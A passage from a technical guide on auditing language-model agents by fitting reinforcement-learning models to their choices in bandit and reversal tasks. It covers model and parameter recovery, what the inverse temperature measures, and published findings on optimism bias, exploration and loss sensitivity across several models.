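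A more direct test is to fit each model to some of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. An auditor can get more data by paying for more model calls, whereas researchers who study people have a limited supply of participants. Holding out whole runs is better than holding out individual choices, because choices within a run depend on each other. It is better still if the held-out runs use a prompt wording that does not appear in the data used for fitting.

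Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, compared models of how 862 people chose in a drifting four-armed bandit. Their best hand-built learning model, which included forgetting and perseveration, correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, where guessing would get 25%. A recurrent neural network, a flexible model with no built-in theory of learning, predicted 68.3%. When the researchers kept the structure of the hand-built model but replaced its equations with small neural networks, accuracy barely changed, at 60.8%. The shortfall evidently came from the assumption that a person keeps only a few running numbers from one trial to the next. That assumption is even less natural for a language-model agent, whose input may contain every past outcome word for word. Fitting a neural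 network to the agent's choices would show how much predictable behaviour the simple model misses.

Sometimes the data can't show which model is better. *Learning From Success or Failure?* compared a model with constant α+ and α− with one in which the two rates change over time. The constant model scored better for 55 participants and the changing model for 54. Participants showed an optimism bias under the constant model and no bias under the changing one. An auditor who finds such a close split should report both results instead of only α− from the model that scored slightly better.

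The auditor should also test the comparison itself through *model recovery*, which means simulating choices from each candidate, fitting all the candidates to every simulated dataset and counting how often the right one wins. Wilson and Collins did this for five models in a two-armed bandit with 1,000 trials. When the simulated choices were fairly noisy, the model that combined learning with perseveration won only 30% of the comparisons on data it had generated. But 97% of its wins were on its own data, assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand. A win for the combined model would therefore be good evidence that an agent perseverates, but a loss would do little to rule it out.

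### Parameter recovery

Even the right model may have parameters that can't be estimated accurately from a given task. Parameter recovery tests this on simulated learners, whose true parameter values the auditor knows. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a simulated learner with α = 0.2 and β = 3. If the fitting works, it should return values close to these. The auditor repeats this for many combinations of values, using the same task and number of trials as in the real experiment, and compares the true values with the fitted ones. Software such as the Python library *cpm* automates most of this.

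Wilson and Collins ran 1,000 such simulations with a single learning rate. Recovery of both the learning rate and β was good when β was between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range. At a very low β, choices are nearly random and reveal little about the values behind them. At a very high β, the learner nearly always takes the better option, and a further increase hardly changes its choices. The upper limit doesn't apply to every task, as *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* tested β values from 1 to 36 in a task with separate wins and losses and found poor recovery only at the low end.

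*BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of parameters are recovered better than others. The figures below are correlations between true and recovered values, averaged over three groups of people who did the Iowa Gambling Task.

| Parameter | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Learning rate after gains (α+) | 0.676 |
| Learning rate after losses (α−) | 0.687 |
| Decay of the perseveration effect | 0.711 |
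| Weight on how often a deck wins | 0.871 |
| Weight on perseveration | 0.924 |

BioLLMAgent combines a classical learning model with fixed preferences from a language model, and these parameters belong to the classical part, which the researchers fitted to human choices. The recovery results therefore don't show how well a language model's own learning rates would recover. But they still matter for an audit, because the parameters an auditor most wants are the ones that recover worst. A correlation of 0.687 means that the true α− accounts for less than half of the variation in the estimates (0.687² = 0.47), compared with 85% for the perseveration weight. This is probably because a weight affects every choice, while a learning rate affects only how quickly choices change after an outcome. The gambling task also has only 100 trials, and an auditor can run many more.

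Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the true and estimated values as well as computing their correlation, because if every estimate of α− came out 0.2 too high, the correlation would be perfect and the estimates still wrong. They also recommend checking whether errors in one parameter go with errors in another. The learning rate and β are the obvious pair to check. If all values start at zero, a first win shifts the log odds of the next choice by αβ, which is 2 both for α = 0.2 and β = 10 and for α = 0.4 and β = 5. Only later choices can separate these two learners, because the effect of that win fades at different speeds.

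An auditor can use the same simulations to decide how many runs to collect. If an operator cares about a difference of 0.1 in α− between two agents, the auditor simulates pairs of agents that differ by that much and counts how often the analysis detects the difference for different numbers of runs.

This is a best case, because the simulated learners follow the fitted equations and a language model almost certainly does not. Accurately recovering the simulated learners' parameters can't show that the equations suit a language model.

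### Simulating the fitted model

To check the fitted model, the auditor runs it on the task and compares its behaviour with the agent's. A model that assumes only that choices repeat can predict the next choice well from the agent's real history, but in a simulation each choice depends on the model's own earlier choices. The simulation would quickly reveal the non-learner from the five-choice example, because it abandons an option just as often after a win as after a loss.

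For a reversal task, the auditor would compare the agent with the fitted model on the lose-shift rate, the number of trials before leaving the old option, and the share of correct choices late in each stretch between reversals. The model should reproduce the agent's results on all three, even though the fitting procedure doesn't target them directly.

A simulation can also fail by performing better than the learners it is meant to reproduce. Wilson and Collins constructed a task in which one of three pictures appears on each trial and determines which of three actions earns a reward. They simulated some learners that used the picture and others that ignored it. A model that used the picture assigned a higher average likelihood to the choices of learners that ignored it than to the choices of learners that used it, because the ones that ignored it were less noisy. When Wilson and Collins ran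 the fitted model on its own, it scored far better than these learners, a mismatch the likelihood had not revealed.

An auditor who finds such a mismatch should correct the learning model before interpreting α−. There is no accepted threshold for how closely the two curves must match, so a report on an agent should show them side by side.

### What β measures

Two features of β make it easy to misread, even when the model fits well.

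**β depends on the reward units.** Softmax multiplies β by a difference in value, which is in whatever units the auditor used for the rewards. In the reversal task with planets E and V, each visit wins or loses 100 coins. The outcomes are one unit apart if the auditor scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, but 200 units apart if the auditor enters the coins as they are. A β of 5 on the first scale becomes 0.025 on the second for the same choices. The learning rates don't change, because they are fractions of a prediction error.

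Rescaling the rewards to a common range removes the arithmetic problem but leaves a deeper one. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, suppose that a participant experiences a reward r as γr, where γ is unknown. The update becomes

V ← V + α(γr − V)

Dividing both sides by γ gives the ordinary update for V/γ, so γ only changes the scale of the values. Doubling γ and halving β leaves every choice probability the same. The usual model gets a unique β only by assuming γ = 1, so van Maanen and Miletić read β as the inverse temperature per unit of weighted reward. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* calls reward value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". We can't tell from an agent's choices whether a high β means that it chooses more consistently or that it treats the same reward as more important.

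This also affects sensitivity to punishment. A loss weight measures losses relative to gains, so the common scale cancels out, but the weight can be estimated only if the task has more than two possible outcomes. If every trial ends in +1 or −1, doubling the weight on losses only stretches the scale and shifts its midpoint, and adjusting β and the starting values can compensate for both changes. The Iowa Gambling Task has losses of varied sizes, so a loss weight can be estimated there. In a task with only wins and losses of one size, α− is the safer measure.

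Even when the units match, β isn't comparable between tasks. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people's estimated β fell when the outcomes became noisier. An auditor should compare two agents' β only if both did the same task with the same rewards and settings.

**At temperature zero, β measures misfit.** A fitted cognitive model can fail to predict a choice because the choice was random or because the model is wrong. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, try to tell these apart by also fitting a neural network. If the network predicts a participant much better than the cognitive model does, the cognitive model is missing something. If it predicts no better, the participant is probably noisy. In simulations with three kinds of learner, this comparison correctly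 identified whether the cognitive model was the right one about 86% of the time.

An agent sampled at temperature zero always makes the same choice when given the same prompt, apart from small rounding effects, so it has no choice noise for β to measure. A perfect learning model would predict every choice, and the fitted β would reach its upper bound, as in the five-choice example. Any lower value reflects errors in the learning model. Schubert and colleagues sampled Claude v1.3 at temperature zero, so a low β for it would not be evidence of random exploration. The agent might be reacting to the machines' labels or to the order of the last few payoffs, neither of which appears in the equations.

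At higher temperatures, β mixes real noise with misfit. To separate them, an auditor can send the agent the identical history 100 times and count its choices, which is impossible with people because their memory of a trial can't be erased. If the fitted model gives A a probability of 70% and the agent chooses A about 70 times, the model has estimated the noise correctly for that history. If the agent chooses A all 100 times, the 30% probability that the model gave to other choices is misfit. Repeating this test for a few dozen histories is a small addition to the main experiment and makes β much easier to interpret.

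### Letting a program search for the model

The candidate learning models so far all come from psychologists' ideas about people and animals. In a newer approach, a language model writes the candidates as short programs. Each program is scored on the recorded choices, and the language model then tries to improve the best ones.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve, a program-discovery system from Google DeepMind, to study repeated rock-paper-scissors. People and four language models played 300-round games against 15 bots, all of which a player could exploit by tracking patterns in their moves. AlphaEvolve searched for programs that predicted each player's moves, with separate scores for predicting held-out data and for being easy to understand. The researchers then picked the simplest program that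 predicted almost as well as the best one.

These programs predicted better than a model that the researchers had adapted from behavioural game theory, and at least as well as a recurrent neural network. All of them combined learned values with a record of the opponent's habits. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B counted how often the opponent played each move. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro counted each move separately according to the move before it, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 also won more often than people did, which is consistent with the larger records in their programs.

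For an auditor, the most useful finding is that the program for people predicted the language models' choices less well than the models' own programs did, and that the models' programs likewise predicted people less well than the program for people did. A model built for human learners can evidently miss structure in an agent's choices. The search still draws on human ideas, because the language model that writes the programs was trained on the existing literature. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour that fit the data, and don't claim that the networks work this way internally.

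An automated search can also produce programs that score well by cheating, so a low BIC means very little unless the programs are checked. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system that rejects programs that use the choice they are meant to predict, use future outcomes or give random answers. It also removes parameters that duplicate each other or barely vary between people. On a planning task, switching off both safeguards improved the average BIC from 221 to 158 in one set of searches, but the results varied wildly between searches, and nearly 18% of the accepted programs gave different answers to identical inputs.

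DisCo's result for a reversal task affects how an auditor should interpret α−. In data from 386 people choosing among three options, the standard model explained individual differences with separate α+ and α−. DisCo found a better-scoring model with a single learning rate, in which the values of unchosen options fade. In this model, people differ in how quickly they forget the alternatives rather than in how they weigh losses. Unlike the standard model, it predicts that people will take longer to return to an option the longer they have left it unchosen, so an auditor could test an agent for forgetting by varying the time between reversals.

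If automated search gives each agent its own program, the parameters no longer mean the same thing across agents, and an operator can't compare them. A fixed set of models avoids this problem. After an automated search, the agents need a shared program, which loses some accuracy. In the rock-paper-scissors data, that loss was small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, whose programs predicted each other's moves almost as well as their own. GPT OSS 120B's program predicted the other agents' moves poorly, so including it in the comparison would have required a different cognitive model.

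## What fitted parameters have shown about language models

Researchers have fitted learning models to the choices of several dozen language models. The language models discussed here were released between 2022 and 2025, with GPT-5 among the newest, so an operator can't look up a current agent's parameters in these studies. The results still help determine whether language models have learning dispositions, how much these differ between models, and what changes them.

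### Optimism

Schubert and colleagues ran Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, on their four-casino task 50 times, with 96 choices per run. They fitted each run separately and got an average α+ of 0.87 and an average α− of 0.10. A model with two learning rates described the choices much better than a model with one, with an average posterior probability of 0.93, calculated from BIC. People also show an optimism bias in this task, but a smaller one.

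With learning rates this far apart, a single win has a lasting effect. An estimate that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.94 after one win and takes six losses in a row to fall back below 0.5. The estimate for a machine that pays out half the time settles around 0.90.

The bias depended on who had made the choice. In another of their tasks, some blocks mixed Claude's visits with another player's, and the prompt reported that player's wins and losses. For Claude's own choices, α+ was 0.35 and α− was 0.08. For the other player's outcomes, a single learning rate for wins and losses described the data better than two, though the evidence was weaker (posterior probability 0.77). Claude also used the other player's results. By the end of a block, its regret (the payoff it missed by not choosing the better machine) was 0.02 points per choice, compared with 0.07 when it played alone.

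If current models behave similarly, the wording of an agent's log could matter, because an agent that takes over a half-finished repair might weigh the previous agent's successes and failures more evenly than its own. The bias also varied for the same model, from 0.77 in the casino task to 0.27 in this one.

A simpler explanation for all of these results is that Claude tended to repeat its own choices. If the fitted model has no perseveration term, this habit can produce a low estimate of α−. When the prompt also gives the payoff of the unchosen machine, the same habit looks like a tendency to discount good news about that machine. There should be no asymmetry for another player's outcomes, because the agent has no choice of its own to repeat.

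None of the learning models that Schubert and colleagues fitted had a perseveration term, and leaving that term out produced a false optimism bias in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could have produced the pattern. The fits are therefore good evidence that Claude v1.3 stayed with machines that had paid out, but weaker evidence that it learned more from wins than from losses. The difference matters to an operator because an optimistic agent returns to a command because it once worked, while a habitual agent may also return to one that never has.

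Other models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on five bandit tasks that revealed the payoffs of both chosen and unchosen machines. They fitted separate learning rates, which averaged 0.48 for outcomes that confirm the agent's choice (good news about the chosen machine or bad news about another) and 0.17 for outcomes that count against it. These fits also had no perseveration term, and Hayes and colleagues note that a higher rate for confirming outcomes makes the fitted model repeat its earlier choices.

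Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the casino task ten times on each of 35 models. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because 24 of the models are versions of Llama 2. Nearly all of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail had a very strong optimism bias, and the only exception they name is Google's text-bison.

### Whether optimism is a mistake

An optimism bias can help an agent earn more when success is rare, but it is harmful when success is common. For two options that succeed 10% and 20% of the time, equal learning rates produce estimates that settle around 0.10 and 0.20. If α+ is four times α−, the estimates settle around 0.31 and 0.50. The gap nearly doubles, so a softmax rule with the same β picks the better option more often. For options that succeed 80% and 90% of the time, the same bias shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.03. These comparisons leave aside the extra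 noise that a high α+ brings.

This calculation assumes that the agent learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Schubert and colleagues avoided that assumption by training small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to maximize reward in their three tasks. Each training game used new win probabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on the same problems they had given Claude.

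The trained networks did better than both Claude and people. Fits to their choices showed the familiar pattern of an optimism bias for machines they had chosen, the opposite bias for machines they hadn't, and no bias for choices someone else had made. Earlier work had shown that networks trained this way come close to the best possible strategy for their training tasks. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks, and that the human optimism bias may not be a bias.

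The argument is convincing as a claim about choices. If a near-optimal player looks optimistic when we fit two learning rates to it, then looking optimistic doesn't show that Claude was playing badly. It is less convincing as a claim about beliefs. When every win probability is equally likely beforehand, the correct estimate for a machine after w wins in n plays is

(w + 1) / (n + 2)

and each new outcome moves this estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error. That fraction is the same for wins and losses, so an ideal player's beliefs are perfectly symmetric. The asymmetry in the fits must then come from something the two-rate model leaves out. It might be the learning rate, which should shrink as evidence builds up, or a policy of staying with a machine that has paid. The experiment that defends optimism as rational is thus also a reason to doubt that α+ and α− measure how an agent updates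 its beliefs.

The defence also applies only to tasks like those the networks trained on, where the slot machines kept the same odds throughout a game. It doesn't extend to reversal tasks, where learning less from losses can reduce reward. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models still show the bias when it loses them reward, and they cite an experiment in which people did. A similar fit also doesn't establish a similar cause, because Claude was trained on text and not to win at slot machines.

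### Learning which option is better, but not how good it is

An agent can learn that one option is better than another without learning much about how good either one is. Hayes and colleagues tested for this with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines in the first pair paid $15 and $18 on average, those in the second $21 and $24, and so on up to $36. After 15 rounds with each pair, the agent had to choose between machines from different pairs, without seeing any more payoffs. An agent that remembered only which machine was better in each pair would choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine, because the $18 machine had paid more than its partner and the $21 machine had paid less.

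Their learning model gives each payoff a subjective value

v = (1 − ω)·x_abs + ω·x_rel

before the usual update. Here x_abs is the payoff's position between the lowest and highest payoffs so far, from 0 to 1, and x_rel is its position among the payoffs of the current round. With two machines, x_rel is 1 for the better payoff and 0 for the worse. The weight ω says how much the comparison counts.

Averaged over tasks and language models, ω was 0.13 when the prompt only listed the payoffs. Even a value this low is enough to cause mistakes. In the task with eight machines, payoffs ran from about $12 to $39, so x_abs is 0.22 for $18 and 0.33 for $21. With ω = 0.13, the $18 machine is worth 0.32 and the $21 machine only 0.29. When the prompt also stated which machine had paid more in each round, the average ω rose to 0.26, which makes the two machines worth 0.42 and 0.25.

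The raw choices are consistent with the fits. In this task, a perfect player would pick the machine with the better record relative to its original partner in 62.5% of the new choices. The language models did so in 72% with the plain prompt and 93% with the comparisons. Across all five tasks, the comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the new pairings from 77% to 73%.

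A deployed agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose it has compared two unreliable download servers, and separately two reliable ones. If the best server goes down, the agent may switch to the winner of the unreliable pair, even though the loser of the reliable pair would work more often. An auditor who fitted only α+, α− and β to choices within pairs could not predict this. The tendency doesn't seem to require chat training. Gemma 7B, which Hayes and colleagues tested straight after pretraining, also favoured the winners in 91% of the new choices when the prompt spelled out the comparisons. In earlier work they found that asking a model to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias, so an operator may be able to fix it with the prompt.

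### Exploration

In the horizon task, nearly all of the seven models that Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss earned more than people but explored very little. The exception was the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which explored at random more than people did. The version without chat training behaved quite differently, so later training can evidently change how a model explores.

Those models had to answer immediately. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* tests what changes when models reason first. The researchers told three ordinary chat models either to answer directly or to think out loud, and they ran two reasoning models with built-in reasoning turned up and with it turned down or off. Each model played 300 ten-round games with two arms and 15 runs of 300 rounds with four arms whose rewards drifted. The human data came from 45 people on the first task and 31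 on the second.

Their learning model tracks the expected payoff Q of each option and the uncertainty S of that estimate, measured as a standard deviation. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β[Q + φS + ρ·I])

where I is 1 for the option the agent chose last and 0 for the others, so ρ measures perseveration. The uncertainty bonus φ measures directed exploration. With φ = 1, an option whose payoff is uncertain by 10 points is as attractive as a fully known one that pays 10 points more. The table gives the estimated group averages, including those for UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that adds an explicit bonus to options it has tried less often.

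| Agent | β, two arms | φ, two arms | β, four arms | φ, four arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.09 | −7.98 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −10.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.08 | −6.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.10 | −2.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −4.42 |
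| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 0.09 | −3.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.11 | −2.93 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.07 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.42 | 2.56 | 0.10 | −4.19 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.06 | −9.98 |

With two arms, reasoning increased both β and φ in all five models. The chat models had practically no directed exploration when they answered directly, but two of the three had more than people when they wrote out their reasoning. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same values as people. The learning model, which psychologists developed for people, predicted this agent better than it predicted people, giving the choices in left-out runs a typical probability of 82%, compared with 72% for the choices of left-out people.

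In the task with four arms whose rewards drifted, φ was negative for every language model and positive for people, who also earned the most. The researchers conclude that language models fail to explore effectively in a changing environment, even when they reason. This would be a problem for an operator whose agent has to notice when an option it abandoned works again. But how strongly φ supports this conclusion depends on how well the fit measures it.

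The researchers checked parameter recovery by simulating 100 learners with parameters close to those of people. The average fitted φ was 0.872, compared with a true value of 0.879, and recovery was about as accurate for β and ρ. This supports the human estimates, but the check didn't cover φ values between −2 and −11, where the language models' estimates fell in the four-armed task.

The researchers describe the fit as a projection: it finds the parameters whose behaviour comes closest to the agent's. They tested this idea on algorithms with known rules. One was ε-greedy, which takes the option that has done best so far, except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it chooses at random. As they raised ε from 0 to 0.9, the fitted β fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01. In the two-armed task, the fit gave UCB a positive φ, as expected from its built-in bonus. Both results suggest that a fit can describe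 an agent usefully even when the agent doesn't follow the model's equations.

Other results from the same algorithms are less reassuring. At ε = 0.9, the fit gave ε-greedy a φ of 27, although this algorithm ignores uncertainty. In the four-armed task, the fit gave UCB a φ of about −10, although UCB is designed to seek out uncertain options.

The result for UCB probably arises because UCB and the fitted model treat different options as uncertain. The fitted model assumes that payoffs drift, so its S for an option grows every round that option goes unchosen. UCB assumes that payoffs are fixed, so it has little reason to return to an option it has already tried many times. It therefore neglects the options that the fitted model treats as most uncertain. The language models may have made the same mistake, since, like UCB, they relied most heavily on the best-looking option around round 50 and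 adjusted only later. If so, a negative φ would mean that an agent hasn't allowed for change, and it might explore well once told that conditions can change.

The φ of 27 is so large partly because β multiplies φ in the equation, so an agent with a tiny β needs a very large φ for uncertainty to affect its choices. The product βφ is safer to compare. For GPT-4o mini with four arms, thinking out loud moved φ from −8.0 to −10.5 but βφ from −0.75 to −0.46, so uncertainty deterred the agent less, although φ alone suggests the opposite.

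β has a problem of its own here. The researchers varied the sampling temperature of the chat models and found no significant change in the fitted parameters. If β measured the randomness of sampling, it should have gone up when they lowered the temperature. Much of the "random exploration" in the table is therefore probably misfit.

Another learning model, which measures how quickly an agent stops exploring as it gains experience, classed o3-mini as settling too early on whichever arm is ahead. But o3-mini's φ in the two-armed task suggests that it explores more than people do. Both could be true if o3-mini checks uncertain options in the first few rounds and never returns to them, but an auditor who reported only one of these numbers would mislead the operator.

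### Does reasoning make models learn like people?

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion from it, two skills that a bandit task mixes together. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The agent presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then has to name the one that favours red. Only the final answer counts, so the task doesn't measure how an agent reacts to gains and losses. The researchers tested 46 people and 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort.

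A perfect player would name the right button in 68% of games, and people did so in 61%. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. With high reasoning effort, the eight language models lost 5.1 points through wrong presses and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. More reasoning reduced the models' loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points, but their loss from wrong presses by only 3.0.

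The fitted memory parameter is zero if all evidence counts equally, positive if older evidence fades, and negative if the earliest evidence dominates. A second parameter works like an inverse temperature for the final answer, and a third measures perseveration. With more reasoning, the memory parameter generally moved closer to zero, the final answers followed the evidence more consistently, and perseveration tended to fall. When Guiomar and colleagues simulated the task with the fitted models, the simulated losses matched the real ones closely for conclusions (a correlation of 0.95) and fairly well for presses (0.75).

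They describe these changes as a shift towards human-like strategies. The parameters did become more human-like, but people are good at this task, so almost any agent that improves will become more like them. The remaining errors are unlike human ones, because people gather evidence nearly perfectly and sometimes misjudge it, while the reasoning models judge it well but gather it less efficiently. The best strategy is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the right one, and the reasoning models did this less consistently than people. An agent like this, when diagnosing a failing command, might interpret every log correctly and still waste time on the wrong tests.

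Among 19 open models, the type of training (for direct answers, for short written reasoning or for extended reasoning) accounted for 59% of the variation in how consistently the final answer followed the evidence, while size accounted for 15%. Fine-tuning on people's choices in psychology experiments didn't help the two Centaur models, which are based on Llama. They performed close to chance, and their parameters were far from those of people. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a new version of a model keeps the dispositions of the old one, particularly if the developer has changed how it trains the model to reason.

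### Sensitivity to punishment

The casino fits suggest that language models are little affected by bad outcomes, but results from the Iowa Gambling Task seem to suggest the opposite. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on this task. The study changed the wording and payoffs so that the models would gain less from having read about the original, and compared their results with those of 120 people. All five models picked the good decks more often than people did.

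The learning model includes a loss weight, λ. At λ = 2, losing $10 counts as much as winning $20. Four of the five language models had a higher λ than people, while GPT-4o didn't differ significantly from people. All five reacted more strongly than people to the size of an outcome, relied more on their accumulated experience and chose the highest-valued deck more consistently.

The bad decks in this task are bad only because of their penalties, so an agent with a high λ, which gives losses extra weight, will find the good decks sooner. A high λ is therefore not evidence of excessive caution.

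Li and colleagues found that the models differed in a way λ does not capture. The two good decks pay the same in the long run, but one has rare penalties and the other has smaller, more frequent ones. In the last ten rounds, people chose them about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with frequent penalties. Claude and o4-mini preferred different decks even though both had a higher λ than people. This preference might matter more to an operator than λ, for example when an agent has to choose between a tool that often fails harmlessly and one that rarely fails but does more damage when it does.

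Claude v1.3's very low learning rate α− and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high loss weight λ are compatible, because they come from different models and measure different things. Suppose an option's estimated value is 0 and the agent then loses 10 points. In a learning model with both parameters, the estimate falls by α− × λ × 10, which is 2 if α− is 0.2 and λ is 1, and also if α− is 0.1 and λ is 2. Schubert and colleagues fitted separate learning rates and no loss weight, while Li and colleagues fitted a loss weight and no separate learning rates, so in each study only one parameter could reflect an unusual reaction to losses. To compare the two Claude models, an auditor would have to fit the same learning model to both on the same task.

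A high loss weight in one task doesn't predict that the same agent will be cautious in another. Li and colleagues also used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. The agent sees how many boxes there are of each colour, picks a colour and bets a share of its points on it. People bet little when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. The language models adjusted their bets less. Gemini mostly bet less than 30% of its points and GPT-4o less than 50%, while Claude always bet more than 60%.

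Fitted risk aversion was higher than in people for GPT-4o and Gemini, and lower for Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Those last three had all given losses more weight than people did in the Iowa task, so their high λ there was not a sign of general caution. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% of their points at every split, including six to four, and finished with the highest scores.

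## How far the estimates depend on the task, the prompt and the fitted model

Published estimates mostly come from different agents, tasks and learning models, so any of these could explain a difference between two estimates. Their effects are easier to separate in the work of Wang and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on their reversal task with planets E and V under two schedules, and fitted two learning models to the same choices.

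### One task under two schedules

The fixed schedule cycles through "E better", "equal" (both planets win half the time) and "V better" in that order. The random schedule switches to one of the other two states at random. Each language model did 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule. The human figures come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with the same design.

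| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Trials on the old planet | Regret (coins) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
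| People | | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Regret is the expected loss from choosing the worse planet in the first 20 trials after a switch, or until the next switch if that comes sooner.

All three language models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. They differed from people after losses, when people switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 less than a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek almost never.

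The number of wins shows little of this. The two planets' win rates average 50% in every state, so an agent choosing at random would win about 125 times. People won only 137 times, because the program moves to the next state soon after a player finds the better planet. DeepSeek's 84 wins are far below chance, presumably because it tended to adapt just as the fixed cycle moved to the next state. Its regret of 812 coins is close to the maximum of 960, which an agent would lose by choosing the wrong planet for all 16 trials of the longest possible stretch.

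All three agents stayed longer with the old planet under the random schedule, and Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable switches make language models more persistent. Their definition of persistence probably explains much of the increase. They count how long an agent keeps choosing whichever planet was better the last time the two differed. Under the fixed schedule, that planet is always the wrong one when the count starts. In a quarter of cases under the random schedule, however, the state goes from "E better" to "equal" and back to "E better", so correct choices of E are counted as persistence. For Gemini, an average count of about 18 trials in those cases would account for the whole rise from 7.2 to 10.1.

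### Two models of the same choices

Both learning models score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and start each planet at a value of 0. The *two-rate model* has only the parameters α+, α− and β. The *counterfactual model* also updates the value of the planet the agent didn't choose, as though that planet had produced the opposite outcome. It multiplies the learning rate for this extra update by κ, which lies between 0 and 1.

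| Agent | Schedule | Two-rate: α+ | α− | β | Counterfactual: α+ | α− | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.71 |
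| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 0.82 |
| People | | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

Whether Gemini has an optimism bias depends on which model the auditor fits. Its learning rates are practically equal in the two-rate model, but α+ exceeds α− by 0.23 in the counterfactual model. An operator who wanted the less optimistic of Gemini and GPT-5.2 would pick Gemini using the two-rate model and GPT-5.2 using the counterfactual model, even though both models were fitted to the same choices.

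Part of this disagreement comes only from how the models are parameterized. Choices depend on the gap between the two values. If the values start out equal, a loss moves the gap by α− in the two-rate model and by α−(1 + κ) in the counterfactual model, where both values change. For Gemini under the fixed schedule, both amounts are 0.26. Its α− is lower in the counterfactual model because each loss changes both values. The models do differ on the effect of wins, which move the gap by 0.25 in the two-rate model and by 0.68 in the counterfactual model.

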